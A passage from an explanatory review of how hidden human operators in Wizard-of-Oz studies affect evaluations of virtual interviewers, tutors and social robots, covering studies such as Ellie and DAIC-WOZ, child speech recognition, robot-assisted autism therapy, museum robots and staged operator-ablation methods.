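| Characters per second | 6.04 | 6.56 | 7.29 | 7.77 |
| Stretches with a filler such as "um" | 26.9% | 30.0% | 46.1% | 30.1% |
| Stretches with a sign of listening such as "uh-huh" | 10.7% | 11.8% | 9.5% | 17.1% |
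| Stretches with laughter | 2.4% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

In both tasks, people laughed more, spoke faster and gave more signs of listening when there was an operator. But with an operator they spoke in longer stretches to the listener and shorter ones to the interviewer, and their use of fillers also changed in opposite directions. A researcher therefore can't apply a correction from one kind of conversation to another, for example by using job interview results to estimate an operated companion's figures without its operator.

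Elmers and colleagues also used programs to predict, from the sound and content of a single stretch of speech, whether the person was talking to an operator. For the listening task, the best programs were right 71% of the time, compared with 64% for always guessing the more common version. For the interview, they were right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for always guessing the more common version.

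ERICA's operators spoke through the robot in their own live voices, while the automatic ERICA used a synthetic voice, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a human voice from that of human judgement. The team also gathered the recordings over several years, during which circumstances changed. The statistical tests appear to count each of the many thousands of recorded stretches separately, although stretches from the same person resemble each other, so the very small p-values make the differences look more certain than they are.

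### Ellie with and without operators

The most direct test of how an operator affects people's opinion of a system is Gratch and colleagues' experiment on real and believed control of Ellie. Of the sessions that passed the first checks, operators ran 57 and software ran 97. People rated Ellie's usability at 73.85 out of 100 when an operator ran it and 67.16 when software did, a difference of about half a standard deviation (d = 0.52). Gratch and colleagues attributed this difference to the automatic version's more frequent errors.

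The comparison leaves out the nine automatic sessions that failed. The reported statistics imply that the 97 automatic sessions included these nine, leaving 88, so about one in eleven failed. The score of 67.16 therefore describes how usable Ellie was when it worked. Someone deciding whether to install Ellie in a clinic would want to know how usable it is for everyone who uses it, including people whose sessions fail.

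If the users in those nine sessions had given scores of 40, the automatic average would have fallen to about 64.6 and the operator's advantage would have grown from 6.7 points to 9.2. In the worst case, with scores of zero, the advantage would have been almost 13 points. The true figure is unknown, but users are unlikely to rate a system well just after it has broken down, so the published advantage is probably too small.

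Another exclusion may have narrowed the gap further. The team recruited 239 people and dropped 21 operated sessions because the operators had found out what the participant believed. It also dropped 64 other people before excluding the nine failures. Most or all of those 64 had failed a check on whether they believed what the experimenter had told them about Ellie. The check may have removed some of the worst automatic sessions, because people who heard that a person was controlling Ellie were most likely to doubt it if the automatic version made an obviously mechanical mistake. It may also have removed some of the best operated sessions, because people who heard that Ellie was a computer were most likely to doubt it if an operator was unusually responsive. The paper gives no breakdown of these exclusions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

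Whether an operator actually controlled Ellie had no detectable effect on fear of disclosure (17.19 with operators, 17.95 without) or on impression management (57.68 and 58.38). The study was too small to show that operators make no difference to how open people feel. The published standard errors give a 95% range for the difference in fear from about 1.1 points lower with the automatic Ellie to 2.6 points higher. Believing that a computer was in control lowered fear by about 2.1 points, so an operator effect of that size would fit the data. The impression management results would also fit an operator effect as large as the effect of belief. Both measures are people's reports of how they felt, and the study did not measure what they disclosed.

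The larger three-group evaluation by DeVault and colleagues found a similar drop in usability without operators. This is weak confirmation because the two papers come from one project and probably share many participants. In the same evaluation, people rated the automatic Ellie as a worse listener but were about as willing to share information with it. According to Pecune and colleagues, 75.8% of its users agreed they were comfortable sharing information with it.

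A plausible explanation is that being a good listener depends on timing and well-chosen follow-up questions, which operators provided, while willingness to share depends more on whether people think someone is judging them. This would fit the effect of belief in Gratch's experiment and the results of a more recent study without hidden operators, *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), in which 47% of 66 people interviewed by an AI said they felt less pressure than they would have with a human researcher. That study had no human interviews for comparison, though, and more people leaned towards a human interviewer (38%) than an AI (20%) when asked to compare the two.

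### What operators leave in the data

Researchers often reuse recordings of operated sessions to train software, and the operator's judgement can unintentionally affect the results. The best-known case involves 189 of Ellie's operated interviews, published as a dataset called DAIC-WOZ. Many teams have used it to build programs that detect depression from what people say. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained some programs only on the participants' words and others only on Ellie's. The programs trained on Ellie's words were slightly better at detecting depression.

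| Words used | Graph-based model | Longformer language model |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Ellie's | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Both, counting someone as depressed only if both programs agreed | 0.90 | 0.79 |

These are F1 scores, averaged across the depressed and non-depressed groups. An F1 score combines the share of a group's members that the program finds with how often it is right when it assigns someone to that group. A perfect score is 1.

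The explanation is that the interviews branch. About halfway through, Ellie asks whether the participant has ever been diagnosed with depression. If the participant says yes, Ellie asks how long ago that was and whether they still go to therapy. A program can learn that these follow-up questions usually indicate depression. In one interview, it relied on just four questions and ignored the rest, including the diagnosis question, which people may hear whether or not they are depressed. When Burdisso and colleagues gave the language model only the second half of Ellie's words, it scored 0.84, the same as for the whole interview. It scored 0.60 with only the first half.

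The operator chose each question after hearing and understanding the participant's answer, so Ellie's words reflected a person's interpretation of what the participant had said. A team that trained a detector on the full transcripts could easily believe it had found signs of depression in participants' language, when the detector was relying largely on the operator's reactions. The operators did not know beforehand who was distressed, so the information in those reactions must have come from the conversation.

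The scores are less reliable than they look because the test group had only 35 people. The figures for the graph-based model work out to five people misclassified from the participant's words and four from Ellie's, a difference of one person. That difference matters less than the fact that the model classified most people correctly from Ellie's words.

The same research group later repeated the work with more data and found the same shortcut in Italian interviews that did not involve Ellie (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026, *When Consistency Becomes Bias*). The language model scored 0.98 from the interviewer's words and 0.79 from the participant's. Hidden operators are therefore not the only cause, because any interviewer who follows up on a "yes" can create the same shortcut.

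Watawana and colleagues also tested their programs on 47 DAIC-WOZ interviews that they had not used for tuning. The graph-based model's score from Ellie's words fell from 0.88 to 0.62, just above the 0.59 it got from the participants' words. The language model now did better with the participants' words (0.68) than with Ellie's (0.53). So the shortcut inflates scores much more on the data used for tuning than on new interviews.

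Removing the interviewer's words is a sensible precaution, but the remaining answers still reflect the operator's choice of questions, such as whether to ask about therapy. A better check is to test the program on sessions that had no operator. *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge* (Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues, 2019) did this in a public competition. Teams could develop their depression detectors on a mixture of operated and automatic interviews with Ellie, but the 56 interviews in the final test were all automatic. The organisers gave two reasons to expect a difference. An operator might steer the conversation towards situations in which depression is easier to observe, and an automatic Ellie might conduct the interview badly.

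There is also some evidence that operated sessions produce worse training data even when no such shortcut exists. Thomason and Litman began their study because of a surprising result in an earlier experiment with a dialogue system, where a small amount of data from the automatic version had trained a better program than a large amount from the operated version. If students speak differently to an operated tutor, a program trained on their answers has learned from speech it will rarely receive in use.

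### Are these people talking through a machine?

Riek's review reports a more basic objection from Weiss, another researcher in human-robot interaction. Weiss argues that a robot with a hidden operator is mostly a stand-in for a person, so the study measures how two people interact *through* a machine and reveals little about how people interact *with* one. If this is right, a hidden operator not only inflates the system's scores but also makes findings about users suspect.

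If the objection is right and the machine is only a channel, people should behave much as they do with the same human face to face. Ellie's recordings can test this. *People hesitate more, talk less to virtual interviewers than to human interviewers* (Faust and Artstein) compared 74 face-to-face interviews with 183 in which operators controlled Ellie. The two operators had also conducted the face-to-face interviews, so the human skill behind both sets was similar.

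| Typical (median) participant | Face to face | Ellie with operators |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | 4,432 | 1,297 |
| Time spent talking | 23 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Words per utterance | 16 | 8 |
| Fillers such as "um" per thousand words | 26 | 46 |

Differences this large do not fit the idea that Ellie was just a channel for the operators. Some of the gap has nothing to do with talking to a machine, because the face-to-face interviewers had seen participants' questionnaire results and asked distressed people more questions. Many of the face-to-face participants were also veterans, although the researchers found almost no differences between veterans and others on these measures. The menu probably explains much of the gap, because the operators could not ask a question that wasn't on it and eventually ran out of things to say.

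The objection is much stronger for studies in which the operator's own voice comes out of ERICA, or the operator's voice and face appear on a Furhat. The machine then passes on most of what a person would do in a conversation, so it is fair to call this a person talking through a machine. Ellie's operators, by contrast, chose among fixed lines in a recorded voice, and the physics tutor's operator only marked answers right or wrong. Participants in those studies were mainly dealing with the designers' script, although a person decided how to apply it.

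Weiss's point is therefore best treated as a matter of degree. The more freely an operator can speak and move, the closer the study comes to measuring an ordinary conversation between two people. But restricting the operator's output is not enough to remove the operator's influence. Although Ellie's operators had only a menu, their understanding still showed clearly enough for a program to use it.

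### When an operator makes a system look worse

An operator can also make a system perform worse than software would. In Miniota's transcript version, the robot took 6.70 seconds on average to reply, while the operator read an imperfect transcript, found a suitable line and clicked on it. People in ordinary conversation typically reply in about a fifth of a second. Software reading the same transcript might well have been faster than the operator, because it would not need to search a screen for a button. The robot's poor rating in that version is partly due to the operator's controls.

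Tight scripts can also limit what a system says. Operators with a fixed menu cannot properly answer an unexpected question or pursue a surprising remark. This limit was realistic when researchers designed Ellie, because software of that period could not reliably write its own replies. But language models can now write fluent questions and follow up on almost any answer, so an older study that used a menu may considerably understate what a current system could say.

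Recent automated interviewers have been rated favourably without a hidden operator. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), people who knew that their interviewer was an AI rated it above the middle of the scale for being polite, clear, motivating, impartial and compassionate, though compassion scored lowest. *Design and Evaluation of Epira* (2026) tested an automated interviewer for infectious disease contact tracing. Everyone completed the interview, and average usability scores were 87.9 and 84.4 out of 100 in two sets of results. These scores come from an adapted questionnaire and a different task, so they can't be compared directly with Ellie's 73.85 with operators. Neither study included a version with a hidden operator, which would be needed to show whether a person would still improve the interview.

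A language model may compose a better reply than any line on Ellie's menu and still send it too early or base it on a word that the recogniser got wrong. An old operated study can therefore underestimate the quality of a new system's wording and overestimate its speech recognition, timing or response to danger. These errors may partly cancel out in a single overall rating. A team using such a study to predict a current product's performance should compare today's software with the operator on each function separately.

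## What happened when social robots lost their operators

Researchers could compare the automatic versions of Ellie and the physics tutor with the operated ones, but social robots seldom allow such a comparison. When a team removed a robot's operator, it usually changed the task too, so that neither a person nor a program had to do the operator's job. For example, a tablet collected the children's answers, or the robot talked without listening. Some of these robots did their new task well, but their results are weak evidence of how well software would have done the old one.

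The review *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* suggests how common this is. It counts a robot as fully autonomous if machines handle all the sensing and acting the robot uses, even if people scripted every behaviour in advance. In 38 of its 70 studies, the robot did not use hearing. Some of the robots that did listen by themselves accepted only a few words such as "yes", "no", "next" and "stop", and one detected only whether the person had answered. A robot can therefore become autonomous because its software improved or because its designers reduced what it had to do.

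### Hearing young children

When a robot talks with young children, listening is one of the hardest of the operator's jobs to automate. *Child Speech Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction* (Kennedy, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2017) measured how well software could do it. At an English primary school, 11 children with an average age of 4.9 counted to ten, repeated short sentences such as "the horse is in the stable" and retold a picture book. The built-in microphones of a NAO humanoid robot and two separate microphones recorded them simultaneously. The team then ran the studio-quality recordings through four speech recognisers.

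Google's speech recogniser was the most accurate. It transcribed 6.8% of the 222 spontaneous sentences exactly, or 17.6% if small grammatical errors were allowed. Microsoft's reached 2.4% by the looser standard, and the other two got none right. Google's recogniser also gave confidence scores for some sentences, so a robot could have acted only on those with high scores. But even with a strict threshold, it would have accepted only 36 of the 222 sentences, and slightly under half of those would have been right.

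The NAO's built-in recogniser identified 74% of the repeated sentences when it had a complete list of them, 53% when it had only a template, and none when it had neither. However, Kennedy and colleagues warn that young children tend not to remember or keep to a list of permitted phrases. Recognition also depended on the speaker's position. When the team played clean recordings of the numbers from in front of the robot, recognition fell from 73% at 25 cm to 27% at 75 cm, and the robot recognised nothing when the sound came from directly beside it. The team concluded that designers should not rely on speech recognition for autonomous robots that talk with children.

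Seven years later, Janssens, Verhelst and colleagues (2024), in *Child Speech Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, gave the same children's recordings to newer recognisers. This is close to an ideal comparison because almost nothing changed except the software. (The 2017 figures cover 34 of the repeated sentences and the 2024 figures cover 50.)

| Recogniser | Exactly right | Right apart from small grammatical slips | Word error rate |
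|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2017 study | 7.5% | 20.3% | – |
| Google, 2024 | 9.6% | 14.7% | 49.0% |
| Microsoft Azure, 2024 | 23.5% | 43.0% | 30.3% |
| OpenAI Whisper, 2024 | 36.8% | 60.3% | 21.3% |

The best recogniser now got three times as many sentences right as the best one had in 2017, but it still got two in five wrong. Google's had hardly changed, so a team that kept using it would have gained little. Janssens and colleagues argue that other software, such as a language model, could often correct the smaller mistakes. This seems reasonable when "horse" becomes "norse", but less so when "dog" becomes "frog" in a story with both animals.

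The recordings were also easier to recognise than real conversation because researchers had cut the children's stories into sentences by hand. When the recognisers received whole stories, pauses sometimes made them stop too early. They often detected no speech in single numbers because the words were too short, and Whisper got only about half of the numbers right. One version reached 88% when the team specified that the input would be a number.

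The best version of Whisper took less than a second per sentence on a graphics processor but about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor, which is too slow for a conversation. Today's recognisers may well do better on all of this, though Huisman (2026), in *Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech*, still describes child speech as challenging for them.

These tests cover only hearing, so they can't show how a whole robot would perform. Because they use recordings, they miss how a child may react when a robot misunderstands, such as by shouting, repeating the word or losing interest.

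### A language tutor that did not need to understand speech

The L2TOR project designed its robot around the results of Kennedy's tests, which it had helped fund. In *Second Language Tutoring Using Social Robots* (2019), Vogt and colleagues describe seven lessons in which a NAO robot taught English words to Dutch children aged five and six. The children played a game on a tablet where, for example, they put one, two or three monkeys in a cage. The tablet registered what they touched, and the robot explained, translated and gave feedback.

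The robot still needed a person for one small job, which was detecting whether the child had spoken. It regularly asked the child to repeat an English word, and a researcher sitting behind the child signalled whether the child had said anything. The robot praised every attempt, right or wrong, so nobody had to judge the pronunciation. The team had tried to automate the detection, but in a pilot the robot sometimes praised children who had stayed silent and sometimes kept waiting for children who had already answered, perhaps in a whisper. The researcher also encouraged children to touch the screen or told them it was their turn, which many reports would not count as operating the robot.

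The study compared four groups. Two had the robot, either with or without gestures that illustrated the words. A third used only the tablet, which played the robot's voice while the robot itself lay hidden in a bag. The fourth danced with the robot and had no lessons. The published paper covers 194 children. An earlier manuscript with 192 gives these averages:

| Group | English words translated into Dutch, soon after the lessons (of 34) | The same, two to five weeks later | Comprehension, soon after the lessons (of 54) |
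|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with illustrative gestures | 7.47 | 8.15 | 29.30 |
| Robot without them | 7.83 | 8.02 | 29.50 |
| Tablet only | 7.70 | 8.42 | 29.38 |
| No lessons | 3.81 | 4.34 | 25.03 |

The lessons clearly worked, but adding the robot to the tablet made no measurable difference. Based on the published spread of scores, the 95% range for the robot without illustrative gestures runs from about 1.7 words worse than the tablet alone to 2.0 words better on the first translation test. The lessons themselves raised scores by about four words, so the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm from the robot.

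In lessons built around a tablet, a nearly autonomous robot taught about as well as the tablet alone. Nobody tested a version in which a person understood the children's speech, so the study can't show whether the robot got worse when it lost its operator. The manuscript reports that children in all groups paid most attention to the tablet, and suggests that a robot with reliable hearing could have taught more naturally.

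Konijn, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Social Robots for (Second) Language Learning in (Migrant) Primary School Children*, tested a robot without a tablet. Their NAO robot told stories to children aged four to six and asked them to point to the picture that matched a word, while a person backed up its speech recognition. Another group heard the same stories from a tablet and tapped the pictures. Over three weekly sessions, the 43 children with the robot improved slightly more than the 20 with the tablet (p = 0.03). They also seemed more engaged and enjoyed the sessions more.

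The robot beat the tablet in Konijn's study, where it had human help, and not in L2TOR, but too much else differed between the studies to conclude that the help made the difference. L2TOR taught English to native Dutch speakers, while most of the children in Konijn's study came from migrant families and were learning Dutch words. The lessons, the tests and the number of sessions also differed. Konijn and colleagues think their robot did better because no tablet distracted the children from it, and they may be right.

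Konijn's own study has a more serious problem. The robot had a human operator, while the tablet worked by itself. The tablet could register exactly which picture a child tapped, but with the robot, something or someone had to see where the child was pointing on a printed sheet. The paper doesn't explain how the robot got this information, so the operator probably supplied it too. The result therefore compares a robot and a person with an unassisted tablet. Letting the same person correct the tablet's reactions would have come closer to isolating the effect of the robot's body.

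In L2TOR, by contrast, the tablet-only group used the same lessons and software, and its children also had to repeat words aloud. The researcher presumably signalled for them too, so this help should not have favoured either side. A small human role distorts a comparison much less when it is present in every group.

### A robot that learned from its supervisor

*Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ guidance* (Senft et al., 2019) is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a robot must perform worse without its operator. The robot accompanied children as they played an educational game on a touchscreen. At first, a person supervised it. The robot proposed actions, such as giving a hint or encouragement, and the supervisor could allow them, cancel them or choose something else. Software learned from these decisions while the robot was in use, gradually producing the program that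 would replace the supervisor.

The team then compared the robot under supervision, the trained robot alone, and a passive robot. With this design, they could answer questions that L2TOR and Konijn's study could not. The difference between the supervised robot and the robot alone estimates what the supervisor still contributed after the training. Children may try harder just because a robot is watching, so the effect of the learned behaviour is estimated by the difference between the robot alone and the passive one. Without the passive robot, similar results under supervision and alone could mean either that the software had learned well or that nothing the robot did had mattered.

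Senft and colleagues concluded that the robot had learned suitable social behaviour from a limited number of demonstrations. This is good evidence that software can take over a person's decisions about when and how to help. It does not establish whether children learn more, which depends on the game, what the supervisor chose to teach, and how faithfully the robot copied the supervisor.

The touchscreen made the achievement possible by giving the software an exact record of every move in the game, so the robot didn't have to understand a five-year-old's speech or work out where a child was pointing. The supervisor also chose from a fairly small set of actions. A companion that holds open conversations would need to learn from much messier information. Its supervisor would often react to things the software never received, such as a tone of voice, so the software would be copying decisions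 without the evidence behind them.

### Autism therapy under supervision

Children with autism often practise skills such as imitation, taking turns and joint attention (looking where someone else is looking) with a therapist. When therapists first used robots in these sessions, a person commonly controlled the robot remotely. DREAM, a European project funded from 2014 to 2019, set out to replace most of this control with software. According to the project's own description, the software interprets the child's movements and signs of emotion, and sorts the behaviour into categories that therapists use. The robot can then act by itself "for limited periods under the supervision of a psychotherapist".

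This is supervised autonomy, and the project has been fairly open about it. Its clinical results appeared much later, in *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025), which reported two randomised trials.

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 69 | 63 |
| Average age | 4.4 years | 5.9 years |
| Setting | Clinic | Simpler equipment, meant for schools or homes |
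| Sessions | 12, twice a week | 5 |
| Outcome compared with standard treatment | Equivalent | Equivalent |

In the first trial, the children with the robot were also significantly more engaged, which The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) describes as more smiling and eye contact. The team had planned an equivalence test from the start, according to MedPath's *DREAM Project Trial*, a copy of the trial's registration. An equivalence test has to show that two treatments differ by no more than a set amount. Failing to find a difference is much weaker evidence of equivalence, since a small trial can easily miss one.

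A therapist supervised the robot's sessions, according to the journal's press release (Byford, *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism*). The trials therefore compared a therapist alone with a therapist and a robot. They support using the robot as a tool in therapy, and the extra engagement is a sensible reason to do so. But they don't show that the robot could treat a child alone or that a clinic would need fewer therapists. To judge the software, a reader would also need to know how often the therapist overrode it and what would have happened without those overrides.

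The trials also can't show what the project gained or lost by moving away from remote control, because no children used the same robot with a remote operator. According to The Star, the researchers themselves raised another limitation, the lack of a group without therapy. If both groups improved equally, some of the improvement may have come from growing older or getting used to the tests.

Some accounts of DREAM go well beyond this evidence. An entry in the UK's 2021 research assessment for the paper *How to build a supervised autonomous system for robot-enhanced therapy* describes the system as "autonomous" and states that it "outperforms human therapists by 10%", without naming the outcome. The description omits the word "supervised", which is in the paper's title, and the clinical trials later found equivalence, with no 10% advantage in outcomes. Someone who read only the entry could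 easily believe that a robot working alone had treated children more effectively than therapists did.

### Stations, shopping malls and museums

Public places were harder for early social robots than classrooms. In trials in Japanese stations and shopping malls, operators often did the speech recognition because software struggled with announcements, background chatter and passers-by speaking from all directions. The robots could then use what people had said to guide them or recommend shops. These trials are useful evidence that the public will talk to a robot, but they can't show how often the robot would have understood people without an operator.

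*Impact of Table-Top Robots on Questionnaire Response Rates at a Science Museum* (Natori, Iio and colleagues, 2025) describes two shopping-mall studies. Shiomi and colleagues found that more people began an interaction when a robot stood beside a display than when the display stood alone, but an operator partly controlled the robot. Okafuji and colleagues found that a robot started more interactions by asking for help than by greeting people or dancing, but they had no comparison without a robot. Neither study, then, tested whether a fully autonomous robot starts more interactions than having no robot at all.

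Natori's team filled part of this gap with an autonomous robot that had a very simple job: asking visitors to a Japanese science museum to fill in a questionnaire. Over 21 days, 8,644 visitors passed the questionnaire table. On seven days, a small robot called Sota turned towards passers-by, gestured and made the request. On another seven, a loudspeaker made the same requests while a cloth hid the robot. On the remaining seven, nothing spoke.

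| | Robot | Loudspeaker only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors who filled in a questionnaire | 10.3% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Average length of free comments, in characters | 10.7 | 11.8 | 21.1 |

The robot roughly tripled the response rate. The people it persuaded wrote less, but the museum still received about 50% more text per hundred visitors than it did with no robot. The robot's advantage over the loudspeaker is less certain, because the loudspeaker did almost as well in the second half of the experiment. A museum planning for the long term might reasonably buy the loudspeaker, which is cheaper.

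This is a success for an unassisted robot, and it has a proper comparison. But Sota's task needed no speech recognition. A camera counted the people in front of the robot, and when the number changed, Sota spoke one of three prepared requests, at least five seconds after its last remark. The team set that minimum because the count was imperfect when people overlapped. Sota's results therefore can't show that software has taken over the speech recognition that operators supplied in the malls.

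Weak results from autonomous robots also need careful interpretation. *One Robot, Many Minds* (Garello, Cocchella and colleagues, 2025) cites an autonomous guide at a British museum that ran reliably, although visitors' attention fell, particularly after the first two minutes of a tour. An operator might have noticed that visitors were bored and held their attention longer, or visitors might have lost interest in any robot once the novelty faded. These explanations can't be told apart without an operated version of the same tour.

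### Robots run by language models

Garello's own robot comes much closer to replacing an operator. Alter-Ego, a wheeled robot with two arms and a humanlike upper body, guided visitors around a maritime museum in Genoa. Visitors could ask for a painting's date or tell the robot to take them to the section about sails. GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated language model from OpenAI, interpreted what they said, wrote the replies and decided where to go next, all of which an operator might have done in an older study. With each request, the software sent the model the robot's location, the areas already visited, details of the exhibits and the conversation so far.

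The robot completed the tour as intended with all 34 participants, and no operator guided or changed its responses. On average, people stayed for 19 minutes and saw between five and six of the seven areas, although only two were compulsory. This is strong evidence that a language model can run a structured tour. But the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8%, and a robot that failed one tour in twenty would have about a 17% chance of completing 34 in a row. Completing a tour is also a weak test, because a robot can reach the last exhibit after misunderstanding several questions.

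The participants also made the task easier. The team had first left the robot among ordinary visitors, many of whom were tired after a long visit and spoke different languages. For the main study, it recruited Italian speakers through mailing lists, paid them and introduced them to the robot. Their average age was 30.5. Changing the sample was reasonable because the team wanted reliable questionnaires, but the 34 completed tours were all with willing participants who shared a language with the robot. Garello and colleagues also found that people's age and earlier experience with robots affected how they rated it, so a typical crowd might rate it differently.

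*Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) describes what can happen when a robot's users haven't been recruited. For three days, a Furhat robot head in a large British church asked visitors about their visit and answered questions on the building's history in six languages. The paper doesn't specify whether a language model wrote the replies, but most of the problems arose before the robot had any words to reply to. Some visitors held up phones to film it, which hid their faces from its camera. Others mistook the separate microphone for a button and tapped it or picked it up, which spoiled the sound. Crowds also gathered around the robot, which was built to talk with one person at a time.

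Putting these field studies together gives a rough picture of the operator's old functions:

| Function | What now performs it | Trouble in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a visitor | Camera software | Phones hide faces, and people in a group overlap |
| Hearing | A speech recogniser and a microphone | Visitors handle the microphone, and crowds add other voices |
| Deciding and wording | A language model, in Alter-Ego | Tours finished, but this doesn't show how many answers were right |
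| Timing | Rules about gaze, distance and silence | Some visitors stare at the robot but never answer |
| Movement | A stored map and software that avoids obstacles, in Alter-Ego | No test for Sota or the church robot, which stayed in one place |
| Safety | Often still a person nearby | One visitor to the church tried to roll the robot's head |

Language models have helped robots most with deciding what to say and how to word it, because a robot no longer needs a menu of prepared lines like Ellie's. Speech recognition has also improved, as the tests with children's recordings show, but a language model may make the remaining mistakes harder to spot because it can reply fluently to a misheard sentence.

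Even software that transcribes a sentence in under a second can start a conversation at the wrong time, because it may not detect whether the person in front of it wants to talk. In the church, some people stood before the robot only to read the information sign beside it, and others were trying to photograph the building. An operator would have recognised immediately what they were doing. The robot treated gaze and closeness as signs of interest, so it sometimes began conversations with people who only wanted to look at it.

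The church robot also had more human support than the word "autonomous" suggests. A researcher walked around the building, watching from a distance, and stepped in when the visitor tried to roll the robot's head. That was the only intervention in three days, and it didn't change anything the robot said, but it may have prevented damage to its motors. A church that bought one would need to decide who would watch over it. Because the researcher kept field notes and made no video recordings, the paper can't show how often each problem occurred or what share of conversations went well.

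Blair and colleagues suggest some cheap remedies: gluing the microphone down, labelling it, putting up a friendlier sign and adding a tablet that displays what the robot has heard. The tablet seems particularly worthwhile because it would let visitors correct misheard questions, which an operator used to do without their knowing.

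## Measuring the operator's share

Comparing a system with and without its operator shows how much the operator contributed in total, but not which of the person's abilities made the difference. The operator may have heard speech the microphone missed, given replies the system couldn't produce, or chosen better among the same replies. A team deciding what to improve needs to know which it was, as does a reader judging how newer software would have done. Operator restriction can separate the effects of these abilities by removing them one at a time while the person continues to operate the system.

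### Operator restriction step by step

Levin and Passonneau introduced the method in *A WOz Variant with Contrastive Conditions* and called it "incremental wizard ablation". In an ordinary ablation study, researchers remove a component from a program and measure how much worse the program performs. Levin and Passonneau proposed instead to replace one of the operator's abilities with whatever the machine has in its place.

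In the first condition, an ordinary operator hears the caller, works out what they mean and decides what to say, and the machine only produces the reply. In the second, the operator cannot hear the caller and sees only the machine's transcript and interpretation, but may still say anything. In the third, the operator must also choose from the machine's own list of actions, such as asking for a name or offering to search. In the fourth, the machine runs alone. The researchers keep the tasks and the kind of user the same throughout, and compare success, time taken and satisfaction.

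The success rates in this example are invented:

| Condition | Success rate | Drop from the row above | Ability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator with full hearing | 95% | – | – |
| Operator who sees only the machine's transcript | 88% | 7 points | Hearing |
| Operator also limited to the machine's actions | 80% | 8 points | Range of actions |
| Machine alone | 60% | 20 points | Decisions |

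The operator contributes 35 points in total, 20 of them through decisions. A large gap in the last row means that the machine has useful actions but chooses badly among them. Levin and Passonneau suggest comparing the operator's choices of action with the machine's, and looking for anything in the conversation that the operator took into account and the machine ignored. If the largest drop came when the operator was limited to the machine's list of actions, that list would be too poor even for a person, and better decision-making would not help much.

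These shares depend on the order in which the researchers remove the abilities. Suppose they first restrict the operator to the machine's short list of actions, and the operator, who can still hear the caller, succeeds 93% of the time. The range of actions then seems to be worth only 2 points. Taking away hearing next lowers success to 80%, so hearing seems to be worth 13 points instead of 7. The total is 15 points either way. The split changes because the two abilities can partly replace each other. An operator who can't hear the caller can make up for it with a well-worded question, which an operator who can hear seldom needs to ask. A team that can run the extra condition could report both orders or average them, which here gives 10 points for hearing and 5 for actions.

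The 20 points for decisions also depend on the order, because they measure human judgement applied to a poor transcript and a short list. To find out how much a better speech recogniser would help, a team should have a person type what users say, as in Dow's gallery installation, while the software makes all the decisions, and then compare the results with those from a real recogniser.

Measuring a small share requires a large study. With 100 conversations in each condition, the 95% range for the 7-point drop would run from slightly below zero to almost 15 points. A team would need about 250 conversations per condition for an 80% chance of detecting that drop, but only about 80 for the 20-point drop. Each operator should also work in every condition that includes a person, or differences between operators could be mistaken for differences between abilities.

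Levin and Passonneau published a plan, without results, for a study with six conditions. They would test three setups, each before and after the team improved the software: an operator with the transcript, an operator with the transcript and the machine's actions, and the machine alone. This would show whether the improvement had narrowed the gap between person and machine. But no operator would hear the caller, so the study would not have measured how much hearing the caller helps.

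### The CheckItOut experiments

Passonneau and others later built CheckItOut, the planned telephone library service. *Toward Habitable Assistance from Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Epstein, Passonneau and colleagues, 2012) reports three experiments with it. The service took orders for books from the 71,166-title catalogue of a New York library that lends Braille and audio books. The team deliberately gave it poor speech recognition, with a word error rate of about 50%. For example, the recogniser turned *Map of Bones* into "nah don't bones". The callers were students rather than library patrons, and they tried to order four books on each call.

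In the first experiment, ten callers made 562 calls to the machine alone. It often asked them to repeat themselves, and it ended 20% of the calls itself.

In the second, ten callers made 913 calls to a version with hidden, restricted operators. The operators could not hear the callers. They read the transcript, searched the catalogue and chose from 43 actions, such as offering a book, moving on to the next one and asking "Did you ask for a title?" The search results contained the right book for only 58% of searches by catalogue number, 33% by author and 28% by title. Even so, Epstein and colleagues report that the operators identified 92% of the requests. But the operators were slow, and 63% of calls reached a six-minute limit before the caller had ordered all four books.

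The 92% probably leaves out requests that the operators abandoned or had no time to finish, because it is too high to be the share of all requests that ended in a correct order. Only 28% of calls ended with all four books correct, and 17% ended with no book. Even if every other call had produced three correct books, the average would be under 2.8 per call, or about three-quarters of the 3,394 requests. The 92% is good evidence that people can work out what a caller wants from a bad transcript, but it overstates how well the whole service worked.

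For the third experiment, the team trained software on the operators' choices and changed nothing else in CheckItOut. The new software took over only when the system lacked a single confident interpretation of what the caller had said. It then decided whether to search the catalogue with the garbled words, what to ask, and when to move on. Ten callers made 505 calls to this version. It needed 65.57 seconds per correct book, compared with 87.89 for the original. It also ordered fewer wrong books, although its calls lasted about 13 seconds longer.

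Callers did not prefer it. Their answers differed on only one of 11 survey questions, where they reported having to pay closer attention. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the persistent questions made the machine's uncertainty too obvious. A study that measured only satisfaction would have missed a 25% reduction in time per correct book.

These experiments are strong evidence that judgement matters, because the recogniser was equally bad before and after the change. The operators coped with bad input partly in ways that software could learn, such as asking for the author when the title made no sense. The averages imply about 3.4 correct books per call for the trained machine and 2.4 for the original. The trained machine therefore probably ordered more books per call than the operators it had learned from, who were slower.

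The experiments can't show that hearing matters less than judgement, because no operator heard the callers. The catalogue also made hearing less important than it would be elsewhere. Few titles resemble "nah don't bones", so a person or a program can search for the likeliest one. A companion robot has no such list to search when someone describes a bad week, so it may be unable to recover a misheard word.

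### Simpler methods

A full restriction study needs at least four conditions and a machine that can already run without an operator. Many teams have neither the money for such a study nor such a machine, but they can still measure part of the operator's contribution.

| Method | When to choose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Show the operator a real recogniser's output | The team has the recogniser it plans to use | Applies only to that recogniser and its users |
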